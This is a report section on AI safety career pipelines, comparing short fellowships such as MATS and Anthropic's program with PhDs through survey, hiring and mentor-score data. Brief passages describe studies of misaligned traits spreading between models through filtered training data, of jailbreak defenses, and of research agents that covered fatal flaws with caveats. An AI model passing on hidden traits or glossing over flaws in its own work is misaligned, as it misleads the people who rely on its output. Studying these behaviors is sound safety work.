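MATS also thought that Iterators, with enough experience, would often fit well in roles meant for Connectors. If so, someone could go from a short program to a job and become a research lead without a PhD. Gleave thinks this route is unlikely to work for most people, and MATS warned that some Iterators might never lead a team. The interviews don't show how often people become research leads this way.

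### Demand in late 2025 and early 2026

By the end of 2025, the field had plenty of talented junior researchers and too few senior people to supervise them. MATS interviewed another 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that this imbalance was making organizations extremely selective. They wanted people who could work with little supervision and preferably set their own agendas.

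Each route has a weakness as evidence of a researcher's ability. Employers gave little weight to ordinary academic references, because professors routinely call their students brilliant, but they trusted safety researchers they knew. A short program can provide a reference from one of those researchers, but employers also said that three months was often too short to tell who was independent and who did well only under close supervision. A PhD gives a student years to show independence, but the employer may never have heard of the advisor who observed it.

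Kidd gave The Cognitive Revolution a similar account in January 2026. Organizations had money and open positions, but each new hire had to be worth the extra work of managing them. He had heard that one person on Anthropic's alignment science team managed 18 people. Employers therefore looked for people who could soon become leads or managers.

Kidd, who runs MATS, the largest of the short programs, also said that fellows who arrive with research experience do much better on average, and that many people should stay in academia and get a PhD. The median MATS fellow was 27, and about 15% of fellows already had a PhD.

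Employers still wanted to hire Iterators most, according to The Cognitive Revolution's interview. Kidd expected Amplifiers to overtake them within a year or two, as AI made technical skills less scarce. Most of the technical organizations MATS interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, for much the same reason. Both predictions could be right, and either would create difficulties for a program that mainly trains Iterators.

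These are predictions by people in a fast-changing field, and MATS describes its 2025 findings as impressions from interviews. In 2024, interviewees disagreed about which skills the field would need later. When a reader asked how well the 2024 report had held up, the interviewer, John Teichman, said MATS hadn't formally checked, but his impression was that the three types still made sense and that employers increasingly wanted Iterators with exceptional research taste.

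### Managers, operations staff and mid-career professionals

If supervision is scarce, a program that adds junior researchers may make the shortage worse. On the podcast Into AI Safety, Kidd called training Amplifiers the low-hanging fruit in growing the field. Good managers with research experience are hard to hire, and programs that test applicants on research and coding may turn away people who would manage well.

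*A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* (2026) argues that fellowships suit people early in their careers but not established professionals, who have to give up a good job, take a large pay cut and join an unfamiliar three-month program with no guarantee of work afterward. The field therefore loses people with years of experience in management, communications and operations.

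The post proposes that organizers directly approach people with strong records and invite them to a weekend workshop. Those who want to change careers could then get a transition grant and help finding a cofounder or a senior job. Praxis, a two-day event for champion debaters, has already tried inviting people this way and running a workshop for them. The author thinks that roughly a week of reading and a weekend workshop could teach a mid-career professional enough about AI safety.

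A commenter doubted this, but thought it might be enough for someone in operations, who could learn the rest on the job. They saw some value in a difficult transition because it selects for committed people, but partly took this back because family obligations can stop a committed person from quitting their job. They added that organizers probably can't tell before the workshop who shares the field's aims, and that brilliant debaters might persuade everyone else to pursue the wrong strategy.

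The same commenter thought the best argument for the proposal was that AI might soon start to improve itself. In that case, it could make sense to recruit quickly even if this did the field some long-term harm, but people should make that choice knowingly.

The criticism applies to some programs more than others. Anthropic designed its first cohort for mid-career technical professionals, and the oldest fellow in a recent MATS cohort was between 55 and 60. The criticism applies best to people who don't want to do research. yams and colleagues found that organizations often succeeded in hiring Amplifiers with little background in AI safety, so a research fellowship may be unnecessary for them unless they will manage research projects and have to judge which ones deserve the team's time.

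### Can AI do the research?

AI already does well when researchers can measure success. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could find training methods that fix problems such as deception or agreeing with a user's false beliefs. The lead author worked on the study in Anthropic's fellows program.

For each of ten problems, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed methods and tried them on a small model. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. The agents could see one another's results and worked for up to 48 hours. They tried to raise a score that combined several safety benchmarks, where zero meant no improvement and one meant perfect performance. A method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero.

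For the human comparison, 28 researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and they produced 30 ideas covering seven problems. They averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the problems. On all seven, the best AI method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

Chen and colleagues don't regard this as a direct comparison. The human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the AI result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck probably inflated it. On three of the seven problems, no human idea scored above zero without harming the model's general abilities, which made the human standard easy to beat.

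Another of their experiments is more worrying for anyone hoping to make a career of good research judgment. They compared 30 runs in which agents started from the human ideas and could improve on them with 30 runs in which agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. Since the agents could revise the human ideas, the lack of iteration doesn't explain this result. However, both groups had read the same literature, and agents given a human idea could abandon it after a fair try, so the experiment may have hidden some of the benefit of a good starting point.

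People had still decided which problems mattered and how to measure them. The same model did much worse without a score to improve. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions from two unpublished papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is given unfamiliar data. For each question, the agents had six days, $3,000 of AI use and further money for computing. The papers' original authors then graded the results as if reviewing for a leading conference.

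The agents did all the engineering, running hundreds of experiments and fixing nearly every technical problem. This surprised the study's collaborators, most of whom had expected the agents to get stuck. The original authors still rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

The agents' initial ideas resembled the authors' own, but the agents gave up on the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five hours. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that human experts later raised. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their claims, and treated fatal flaws much like minor ones.

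Deciding what would count as an answer and recognizing when to start again are skills that Gleave expects a research lead to learn over several years. The evidence is thin, since there were only two papers, and the graders knew that AI had written the results and may have preferred their own approach. A repeat of one task with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, so the problem wasn't unique to Claude.

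Employers see a smaller version of this difference among their own staff. They told MATS that senior engineers notice when AI has designed code badly, while junior engineers often accept the bad design and leave code that someone has to rewrite. Organizations expected to need fewer junior people for technical work within two to five years. But Iterators gain experience through that work, so employers who stop hiring juniors may find it harder to get senior researchers later.

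AI could also help newcomers learn faster. If agents do the engineering, testing an idea might take weeks instead of six months, and a fellow could see several ideas fail in a single program. That would narrow the PhD's advantage in experience, if mentors let fellows choose the ideas. But PhD students would get the same speedup and have years longer to use it.

Much depends on how long the gap in judgment lasts. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their study with more papers and newer models, including Claude Opus 5. If those models can tell a dead end from a promising result, spending five years learning to do the same would look much riskier.

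## What do graduates of the short programs go on to do?

Most graduates who report on their careers have stayed in AI safety, at least for the first year or two, and most have published something. But the programs collected nearly all of this evidence, often from alumni who chose to reply.

### Careers after MATS

In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, the last of which ran in summer 2023, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of those, 78% were doing alignment work (49% in jobs and 29% as independent researchers), and 68% had published.

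That response rate implies about 157 alumni, of whom about 85 didn't reply. The true share was therefore between about 36%, if none of those 85 did alignment work, and 90%, if all of them did. The table gives limits calculated the same way for the survey's other results and for a smaller MATS survey of one extension phase.

| Result | Replies | Share of respondents | If no non-respondent did | If every non-respondent did |
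|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing alignment work | 72 of about 157 | 78% | 36% | 90% |
| In an alignment job | 72 of about 157 | 49% | 22% | 76% |
| Had published | 72 of about 157 | 68% | 31% | 85% |
| Full-time in AI safety after the 2024 extension | 18 of 36 | 61% | 31% | 81% |

The lower limits are too low, since some people who didn't answer the survey surely had alignment jobs. But alumni who have left the field have less reason to answer a MATS survey. If non-respondents were half as likely as respondents to work on alignment, the share among all alumni would be 57%.

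The smaller survey is more informative about what fellows do right after a program. MATS contacted the 36 fellows from its April–July 2024 extension about five months after they finished. Of the 18 who replied, 11 worked full-time on AI safety and four did some safety-related work. Three had no paid position of any kind, which MATS considered a partial failure of its support for departing fellows.

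Six of the 18 respondents were independent researchers and four were doing PhDs. In an earlier survey, almost all respondents had hoped to join an existing safety organization. MATS found no clear case of someone who planned to join a leading AI company and then did so, although one person got a technical job outside safety at such a company. Moving into a PhD seemed easier. The numbers are tiny, but more than a fifth of the 18 did the short program before or during a doctorate.

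MATS's more recent claims are more favorable. In a call for applications, MATS said that 80% of its pre-2025 graduates were working on AI safety or security, with more than 200 of them at organizations such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* similarly claims that over 80% of the first Astra cohort now work full-time in AI safety.

An outside analysis, Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, also put the share working in AI safety at about 80%. Clay reviewed 647 LinkedIn profiles of people who had taken part in nine fellowships, some in research and others in policy or journalism. He calls the result directional because he had no formal definition of working in AI safety and judged many cases by eye.

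LinkedIn also leaves out many graduates. Clay found 218 MATS profiles, about half of the 446 fellows MATS reported by January 2026. People who have left AI safety may not list an old fellowship. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published evidence on hiring, the true share across such programs is unlikely to be much above 80%. It could well be lower, particularly for short or remote programs.

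Some of Clay's 80% were probably still in training. About 11% of the people in his dataset did another fellowship afterward. The rate was 7% for MATS fellows and 20% for fellows at ERA, another research program. He estimated that 4.5%, or around 30 people, worked at leading AI companies outside their safety teams. Someone who thinks those companies are making AI more dangerous would count these careers against the programs.

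### Organizations founded by alumni

MATS also reports that 10% of its pre-2025 graduates have co-founded active AI safety organizations. These include Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, and Timaeus, which studies how models develop during training. MATS also lists Simplex, Leap Labs, Theorem and Workshop Labs. A fellow from the 2024 extension co-founded Decode Research.

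Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive and a MATS alumnus, says Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS." He is well placed to judge, although MATS used his statement to attract applicants. Most of the other founders may have benefited less, because a program that selects ambitious researchers will admit some people who would have started an organization anyway.

Similarly, after Astra, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean co-founded the AI Futures Project, whose forecasts are cited in the earlier discussion of timelines. They first worked with Daniel Kokotajlo through the program, on a scenario that became *AI 2027*.

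The number of founders is the closest these figures come to a count of research leads, but it is a poor substitute. A founder may spend more time raising money than choosing research questions, and some research leads never start an organization. Aryan Bhatt, for example, worked with the researcher Buck Shlegeris during Astra, then joined Redwood Research, where he now runs a team. He also mentors Astra fellows. His career shows that a short program can lead to directing others, but Constellation chose him as a success story, so his case isn't evidence of how often that happens.

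### Papers by cohort

Publications are easier to check than careers because checking them doesn't require a survey. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, part of a May 2026 analysis, tracks papers by people from its fifth to ninth cohorts.

The tracker labels each main program ".0" and each extension ".1", so the extension after the winter 2023–24 program is 5.1, a name MATS also uses elsewhere. Each person appears once, under the latest phase they attended, so the 6.0 group contains only summer 2024 fellows who did not continue.

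| Cohort | Published, main program only | Published, extension too | Published, all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, winter 2023–24 | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) | 33 of 51 (65%) |
| 6, summer 2024 | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) | 57 of 75 (76%) |
| 7, winter 2024–25 | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) | 56 of 73 (77%) |
| 8, summer 2025 | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) | 57 of 96 (59%) |
| 9, winter 2025–26 | 12 of 87 (14%) | – | 12 of 87 (14%) |

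These rows cover 382 people, while the tracker has 584 entries, most likely because anyone who attended two phases has two entries.

In cohorts 5 to 7, 146 of 199 fellows (73%) had published at least once. The share fell to 14% in cohort 9, whose fellows had had only about six months to publish, including time that must have been spent in the program itself. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* attributes the decline largely to time. Mentors also scored cohort 9 at least as highly as earlier cohorts. A fairer comparison would count each cohort's papers at the same number of months after it started.

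One publication is also a fairly low standard. The median fellow in most of these groups had one or two, and co-authors each get credit for the same paper. In January 2026, MATS counted just over 150 papers from all its cohorts. The table includes 215 people who had published by May, so many of them must have shared papers. Cohort 5 averaged more than 40 citations per person, but a few highly cited papers can raise such an average considerably.

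### Does the extension produce the papers?

People who stayed for the extension were more likely to publish in all four cohorts with data. The gap was largest in cohort 6, where 94% of those who stayed published, compared with 62% of those who didn't stay. Across cohorts 5 to 8, the figures were 75% and 59%.

Fellows in 2024 told MATS that after the ten-week main program they had only begun to build momentum and were far from publishable results. Many thought the extension was often the only phase that produced work outsiders could assess. Four more months of full-time research, with some help from a mentor and a research manager, could plausibly turn a promising project into a paper.

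But MATS also selected people for the extension. In 2024, applicants needed their mentor's endorsement, money from an outside funder and a research plan that reviewers rated highly. MATS accepted 36 of the 50 applicants. A fellow with a strong project had a better chance of being accepted and would probably have been more likely to publish even without the extra months. People who didn't continue might also have taken jobs where they had less time to write papers.

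Comparing fellows who barely got into the extension with applicants who barely missed it could partly separate these effects. But MATS turned down only 14 extension applicants in 2024, so even a large effect would be hard to detect in one cohort.

Selection into MATS creates a similar problem. MATS tested whether applications predicted which fellows would publish after the program. Given one fellow who later published and one who didn't, its statistical model ranked the first higher 72–78% of the time, depending on the cohort, compared with 50% for guessing. In cohorts 8 and 9, the strongest predictor was the score reviewers had given the applicant's earlier publications.

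The model probably does worse than this on new applicants, because MATS built and tested it on the same small groups. Still, people who had already published were more likely to publish again, and some of them would presumably have done so without MATS.

The tracker also allows a rough check on survey bias. According to MATS, 39 of 53 respondents (74%) from cohorts 6 and 7 reported a publication in a second alumni survey, from the third quarter of 2025. The tracker's figure for everyone from those cohorts is almost the same, at 76%.

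The survey respondents may still have been unusually productive, because the tracker includes several more months of papers. The survey is less useful for tracking jobs, because its table puts 83–100% of respondents in each cohort at AI safety organizations, while the accompanying text gives a range that starts at 50%. MATS advises treating the survey's results as an upper bound.

### Anthropic's fellows

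Anthropic's published success rates have fallen as its fellows program has grown. In an advertisement with a January 2026 deadline, Anthropic reported that over 80% of fellows in previous cohorts had produced papers and over 40% had received a full-time offer. By autumn, the program had had more than 200 participants, and Anthropic reported that over 65% had published work from their fellowship. It also reported that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts had joined the company to work full-time on AI safety.

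The 80% figure appears to come from very few people. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* attributes it to the first cohort, which Anthropic planned for 10 to 15 people. A later version of the advertisement, in the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*, attributes it to "one of our earlier cohorts." In a group that size, one more paper could change the rate by seven to ten percentage points.

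New fellows who haven't had time to publish could account for the whole decline. If 80% of earlier fellows had published and none of the newest had, the overall rate would drop to 65% once the newest made up about 19% of the total, or 38 people out of 200. Anthropic planned to start a four-month cohort in July 2026 and another in late September or October, so it could easily have had that many fellows with unfinished projects.

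A real decline is also possible. Later cohorts had four months to finish their work, down from six for the first. As the program grew, Anthropic may also have accepted weaker applicants or given each fellow less mentoring. However, the two publication figures measure slightly different things, since a fellow can produce a paper before publishing it, and "published work" may include software.

The hiring rate may not have fallen, because the earlier figure is the share of fellows who received offers and the later one is the share who joined. If 40% of fellows received offers and seven out of eight accepted, 35% would join.

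Even 35% is a high rate after four months, especially compared with the 2024 MATS extension, whose fellows struggled to get into the leading companies. But Anthropic looks for fellows who would be interested in a full-time job there, gives them projects that match its research priorities, and decides whom to hire. Its hiring rate therefore depends on its need for staff as well as on how good the fellows are.

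Two of the projects show what fellows can accomplish in this time. In one, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues studied what they called subliminal learning. They used a model with a preference for owls to generate sequences of numbers, then trained a second model on those numbers. The second model developed the same preference, although the numbers had no apparent connection to owls.

Misaligned behavior spread between models in the same way, even after the researchers rigorously filtered the data. The effect occurred only when the two models shared a base model. Developers often train one model on another's output, so if the first model has a harmful trait, checking the training data for harmful content may not keep that trait out of the second.

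In the other project, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski released open-source tools for tracing circuits, the internal steps a model takes toward a particular output. The tools draw a graph that partly shows those steps. A researcher can then test whether a feature inside the model mattered by changing its value and seeing whether the output changes. People outside Anthropic, including PhD students, can use the tools to do this kind of interpretability research on supported models.

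Another fellow developed a method that can block whole classes of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's restrictions, after seeing only a few examples. Anthropic says the method became a key part of the safeguards it used when deploying more capable models.

Anthropic picked these projects as highlights, so the typical one is probably less impressive. The fellows also had experienced mentors, including Samuel Marks and Owain Evans on subliminal learning. Anthropic's mentors usually suggest the initial ideas, so the results are much better evidence that fellows can carry out research quickly than that they can choose a good question on their own.

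### Can the field absorb them?

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (spring 2026) projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will graduate from research fellowships in 2026. MATS took four years to reach 446 graduates. If 80% of the 2026 graduates wanted to stay in AI safety, 1,600 to 2,000 people would be looking for a job, a grant or another training place. Some already have a PhD place or a job to return to, so they would need fewer new positions than that, but still a large number for such a young field.

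Few advertised jobs are meant for beginners. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69 open roles at eight AI safety organizations on June 17. About four of them (6%) were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had an explicitly senior title. A role counted as early-career if its title included a word such as "intern" or "fellow", or if its description asked for no more than two years' experience, so some of the four may themselves have been temporary training places.

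A one-day count of openings can't be compared directly with the number of graduates in a year. If each early-career role stayed open for two months, these eight organizations would offer about 24 a year. The count also leaves out the leading AI companies, organizations without a public job feed that software can read, and unadvertised jobs, which matter particularly for fellows because they often meet employers through their mentors. Even so, employing most of the expected graduates would take a great many uncounted jobs.

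More money alone wouldn't solve the problem, because there are too few senior people to supervise newcomers. In its late-2025 interviews, MATS also found that some larger organizations had room to grow but couldn't hire because of internal headcount limits. AI companies also give their existing engineers many of the jobs that turn safety research into working products. Most fellows are at a disadvantage for these jobs because they haven't worked with the company's systems and often lack years of software experience.

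In 2024, at least 60% of the fellows who answered MATS's survey near the end of the extension were already concerned about their technical readiness or lack of experience. Some employers have since suggested four-week work trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many candidates as a three-month fellowship. The trials might help employers find the right person, but they wouldn't create more jobs, and participants would complete less research.

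New organizations could create more jobs. *There should be more AI safety orgs*, written when Apollo Research was new, reported that far more applicants met a reasonable standard than Apollo could hire. Apollo's applicants at the time could probably have staffed several more organizations on their own. An alumnus who starts an organization may therefore do more for other graduates than one who takes an existing job. But a new organization needs senior researchers, who are already scarce.

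*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* concludes that additional training programs would still be useful if they aimed at more senior people or at jobs that employers struggle to fill. It says that research managers are particularly hard to find, and that a good one doesn't have to be a great researcher. Adding places for junior researchers looks harder to justify unless employers also find people to supervise them.

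### Would they have done it anyway?

If there are more capable graduates than jobs, a fellow who gets a job may take it from another good candidate. A high employment rate would then overstate how many researchers the program added to the field.

Ryan Kidd has argued that MATS's fellows had poor alternatives. When MATS was accepting about 15% of applicants, Kidd wrote that many rejected applicants were very capable but couldn't find anything better. He thought that without such programs, junior researchers would apply for grants and move to a research hub, "hoping that a mentor responds to their emails." Fellows with earlier safety experience generally told MATS that the program was much better than their other options, or critical for finding collaborators or co-founders.

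This comparison seems reasonable for a newcomer without contacts, but less so for someone who already has safety experience or a PhD and could join another program. Kidd said he would prefer an independent analysis to an internal one. The 2024 survey suggests a substantial effect, but it relies on alumni to judge whether MATS sped up or improved their papers. To do that, they have to guess what they would have written in another job, which is much harder than remembering where they met a co-author.

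The cost of adding a researcher to the field depends on how many fellows would have entered it anyway. As a hypothetical example, suppose 80% of MATS fellows end up in AI safety, but 60% would have done so without the program. Every 100 fellows then add 20 people to the field, so a funder pays for five places per additional researcher. At Kidd's estimate of $40,800 per additional place, that costs $204,000, close to Open Philanthropy's average PhD award. If only 30% would have entered anyway, the cost drops to about $82,000. PhD awards need the same correction, since most of Open Philanthropy's PhD fellows had already started their doctorates.

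MATS could narrow this range by following the 63 people on its summer 2026 waiting list as well as the roughly 120 who received offers. The comparison would be imperfect because mentors ranked the people with offers higher, and some people on the waiting list may later have received a place. Others may have joined Astra or a similar program, in which case the comparison would help measure the value of MATS over its alternatives, but not the value of short programs as a whole.

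## How good are the researchers, and how do they compare with PhDs?

MATS mentors think well of their fellows, but the scores they give can't show whether fellows have become better or worse over time. Comparing fellows with PhD students is even harder, because many people take both routes and studies comparing the two are hard to find.

A "good" researcher could be someone who impressed a mentor, someone whose papers other researchers use, or someone who can later choose their own research questions. A fellow who quickly carries out a mentor's idea may meet the first two standards without ever having chosen a question. The third standard matters most to the argument that PhDs produce research leads, but there is very little data on it.

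There is more data on papers. Most fellows publish something, so where they publish is a more useful measure than whether they do. Of the 53 people from the summer 2024 and winter 2024–25 cohorts who answered MATS's 2025 alumni survey, about 19 reported a paper at a top conference, roughly half of those who had published at all. According to MATS, summer 2024 fellows averaged about 35 citations each by May 2026 and winter 2024–25 fellows about 16, but the later papers have had less time to be cited.

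### What mentors think

The main source on mentors' judgment is an analysis of MATS's application and alumni data, dated May 10, 2026. The earlier figures on papers by cohort come from it too. It has no listed author, and MATS doesn't appear to mention it on its own site. It is probably genuine, because whoever made it had several years of application records and mentor evaluations, and its figures of about 120 fellows and 100 mentors for summer 2026 match MATS's program page.

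It reads like an internal document, and a note about saving something to "project memory" suggests that an AI assistant did some of the work. In several places the written summary doesn't match the table beside it, and the table is more reliable.

Mentors scored each fellow on skill in their field, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. MATS gives the average of the four scores, out of 10:

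| Cohort | Fellows scored | Mean | Middle half of fellows | Scored 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, summer 2024 | 95 | 7.20 | 6.4–8.1 | 22% |
| 7, winter 2024–25 | 76 | 7.34 | 6.5–8.0 | 33% |
| 8, summer 2025 | 106 | 7.16 | 6.6–7.8 | 25% |
| 9, winter 2025–26 | 93 | 7.52 | 6.8–8.3 | 40% |

The written summary gives the share scoring 8 or more as 25–35%, which is narrower than the table's range of 22–40%.

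People in the field disagree about whether participants have been getting better or worse. Before the winter 2025–26 cohort, Ryan Kidd wrote that mentor ratings and coding scores had consistently increased. A critic thought it was very obvious that the typical participant had been getting worse. The scores don't clearly support either claim. Of the first three cohorts in the table, the most recent had the lowest mean.

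Judging by the spread of scores, the rise to 7.52 the following winter is larger than chance would usually produce. MATS also first added some central review of applications at that time, so the rise may reflect a real improvement. But the mentors giving the scores had changed too. MATS had 23 mentors in winter 2023–24 and lists 57 for summer 2025. If half of a cohort's mentors were new and scored one point more generously than those they replaced, the average would rise by 0.5 points with no change in the fellows. That is more than the difference between the highest and lowest means in the table.

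Mentors may also expect more of a fellow in 2026 than in 2024, so they might give the same score to a better researcher. What they reward may have changed too. Kidd agreed with the critic that more mentors now care mainly about running machine learning experiments well, and less about knowledge of AI safety strategy, but he thought this was good. Comparing only scores that the same mentor gave in different years would give a more reliable trend, though that mentor's standards could still have changed.

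The level of the scores is also hard to interpret. In winter 2023–24, MATS asked fellows to rate their own technical skill on a scale where 5 meant average for a researcher in their area. Halfway through the program, mentors rated fellows' technical skill at 7.4 on average. If mentors used the scale literally, the typical fellow was already well above the average researcher after about five weeks. More likely, they treated 7 as an ordinary good score, as people often do.

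The same mentors thought that 77% of the fellows they evaluated could write a first-author paper for a top conference within a year if they wanted to. More than two years later, about 65% of that cohort had published something. Some fellows surely had other plans, but the mentors, who had chosen most of these fellows themselves, seem to have been optimistic.

The best fellows can change in quality without the average showing it. One person who attended in summer 2023 and summer 2025 guessed that quality had gone down slightly. They remembered a few people in the earlier cohort who impressed them a lot, but also more who were very incompetent. If a small number of exceptional researchers produce most of a field's progress, a cohort like that could be more valuable than one with a higher average.

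One MATS mentor complained instead that a large majority of the projects at a recent poster session looked shallow. The mentor thought fellows' careers benefit most from work that outsiders can easily assess, even if their mentors would prefer them to spend the time thinking. A shallow project could still score highly for execution.

### One score or four?

A mentor who rates a fellow highly on one dimension usually rates them highly on the others. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* measured this with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of the four scores that captures the most variation between fellows. That combination would capture about 25% of the variation if the scores were unrelated, and all of it if they always moved together.

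In practice it captured 60–69%, depending on the cohort. It would capture about that much if every pair of scores had a correlation of 0.5 to 0.6, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

MATS calls this a halo effect, in which a mentor's overall impression of a fellow influences every score. This is plausible, especially for commitment to the mission, which doesn't have to go with technical skill. But the same pattern would appear if strong fellows were strong at everything. Scores from two mentors who worked with the same fellow could help distinguish the two explanations. If one mentor's score for skill predicted the other's score for execution, one mentor's overall impression couldn't be the only cause of the link.

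The second-best combination captured another 21–23%, so mentors do distinguish something beyond a general impression. It's unclear what.

### What does selection predict?

MATS has tried to find out whether applications, coding tests and research plans predict how well fellows do. The table shows the results for the three cohorts with enough data. For admission, 50% would be no better than guessing.

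| | Winter 2024–25 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in mentor scores explained by applications | 8% | 34% | 26% |
| Chance that a successful applicant had a higher coding score than an unsuccessful one | 71% | 70% | 78% |
| Correlation between coding score and mentor score | −0.11 | −0.18 | 0.02 |
| Correlation between research plan grade and mentor score | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
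| Correlation between research plan grade and publishing later | 0.08 | −0.03 | 0.04 |

The first row comes from MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, and its figures are probably too high. The statistical model used about five measures for the winter 2024–25 cohort and about nine for each of the later ones, with only 55 to 67 fellows per cohort. With so few people, the same number of random measures would explain about 9%, 14% and 17% of the variation in the three cohorts by chance. The standard correction for this lowers the results to roughly 0%, 23% and 12%.

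The two later cohorts may have done better because MATS had added reviewers' scores for things like research independence and publication record. Much of the remaining variation probably depends on the project and on how well the fellow and mentor get along, which an application can't measure.

MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* looked at CodeSignal's test of general programming ability. Applicants with high scores were much more likely to get into the program, but their mentors rated them no higher than other participants.

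This doesn't show that programming is useless for safety research, because MATS only has mentor scores for people it admitted, and most of them program well. In winter 2023–24, 40% of those accepted had a perfect score, compared with 15% of applicants. Anyone admitted with a low score presumably had other strengths, which would further hide the value of programming.

The same problem affects MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?*, which covered 87 applicants. The applicants' selection scores had almost no relationship with their results on a separate take-home test, but the relationship would probably be stronger in the whole applicant pool.

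The results support the analysis's recommendation to stop using the coding test to rank strong applicants, but they give little reason to admit people who can't program. MATS concludes that applications may identify people who are unlikely to succeed, but that fine distinctions within the top fifth are largely guesswork.

Research plan grades did little better. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* (SRP and FRP are names for the research plan) describes the correlations with later publications as modest but generally positive, but in the table they are close to zero, and some are negative. Winter 2025–26 fellows had also had little time to publish, so that cohort couldn't have shown much about whether the grades predict publications.

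The grading criteria may explain part of this. In winter 2023–24, a fellow could earn 60 of the 100 points for explaining a risk from AI and how research might reduce it, and 40 for the planned work. Scores weighted this way may not predict who will run good experiments or produce a paper.

MATS also has mentor scores and publication records for many of the same people. Checking whether highly rated fellows go on to publish better papers would be one of the most useful ways to use this data, because it would show how far to trust the mentors' scores.

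### What alumni think they gained

The 2025 survey received 123 voluntary replies. When asked how MATS had helped them, 32 respondents mentioned research or technical skill, 30 a stronger resume, 24 professional connections, 21 a reference from their mentor, and 13 individual support from MATS staff.

Skill was the most common of these answers, but resumes, connections and references together make up 75 of the 126 mentions, and all three can help someone get hired without making them a better researcher. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* is therefore partly right to summarize the answers as connections and resumes, "not direct skill development", but it is wrong to exclude skill.

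The survey data also contain at least one likely error. The table lists 94% of the 18 respondents from the summer 2025 extension as being at AI safety organizations and 100% as being at leading AI companies. Some people on company safety teams could reasonably count as both, but this is unlikely to be true of nearly all the respondents.

In an earlier survey, fellows rated themselves on a 10-point scale at the start and end of the winter 2023–24 program. Their average ratings rose by 1.9 points for knowledge of the field, 1.5 for technical skill and 1.4 for research taste. These are large gains for ten weeks of research, if fellows judged themselves accurately. The smallest gain was in taste, which Gleave thinks takes years to develop.

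### People on both routes

In winter 2023–24, 10% of the 63 MATS fellows already had a PhD and about 18% were working on one, which is about 17 fellows in total. In summer 2023, 13% had a PhD and 10% were in a PhD program.

PhD students also teach in the short programs. Three of the 23 MATS mentors in winter 2023–24 (Stephen Casper, Erik Jenner and Caspar Oesterheld) held Buterin PhD fellowships from the Future of Life Institute. If funders stopped supporting PhDs, the short programs might eventually have fewer mentors to choose from.

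MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* compares mentors' ratings of 86 fellows from winter 2025–26 by the type of referee they had, which may not reflect the fellows' own backgrounds in academia or elsewhere. Mentors gave the 40 fellows with a referee from academic AI or machine learning an average rating of 7.18, compared with 7.67 for the other 46. Fellows with a referee from an AI safety organization averaged 7.65, compared with 7.31 for those without one.

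This is weak evidence about PhDs, because an undergraduate can also have a professor as a referee. The nine fellows with an academic referee from another science or engineering field had the highest average, 7.90, so academia as such doesn't seem to be the problem. With so few fellows and several kinds of referee, one or two gaps of this size could easily occur by chance.

### What became of the PhD fellows?

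Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute gave PhD fellowships to about 51 people, counting the five who held both only once. The table lists seven who have since run an organization or lab, or supervised other researchers.

| Fellow | Fellowship | Later role |
|---|---|---|
| Chris Maddison | Open Philanthropy, 2018 | Co-supervised a PhD student at the University of Toronto by 2020 |
| Ethan Perez | Open Philanthropy, 2020 | Mentored MATS fellows in 2023 |
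| Adam Gleave | Open Philanthropy, 2022 | Runs FAR.AI |
| Stephen Casper | Future of Life Institute, 2022 | Mentored at MATS in winter 2023–24 |
| Erik Jenner | Future of Life Institute, 2022 | Mentored at MATS in winter 2023–24 |
| Zhijing Jin | Future of Life Institute, 2022 | Assistant professor at the University of Toronto |
| Caspar Oesterheld | Future of Life Institute, 2023 | Mentored at MATS in winter 2023–24 |

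Maddison supervised Dami Choi, a student in Open Philanthropy's 2020 class, so one Open Philanthropy fellow was helping to train another within two years.

These seven show that some PhD fellows become research leads, and that a few start supervising others before they finish their PhDs. They don't show how often this happens, because fellows who direct other people are easy to find. Calculating a success rate would require tracing the other 44, including anyone who left research, and Open Philanthropy's class pages describe fellows only as they were when they won the award.

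The Future of Life Institute's list of results isn't a fair sample either. Eleven of its 15 papers come from Jin's lab. The other four date from 2023, so the institute probably stopped updating the list for most fellows. Many fellows are also too early in their careers to judge. Someone who started a PhD in autumn 2022 and took the median time would finish in 2028.

Even a complete record wouldn't show what the PhD had added, because some of Open Philanthropy's fellows were already accomplished when it chose them. Maddison, for example, had won a best paper award in 2014 and was a founding member of the project behind AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing AI. The same problem arises with MATS fellows who had published before they arrived.

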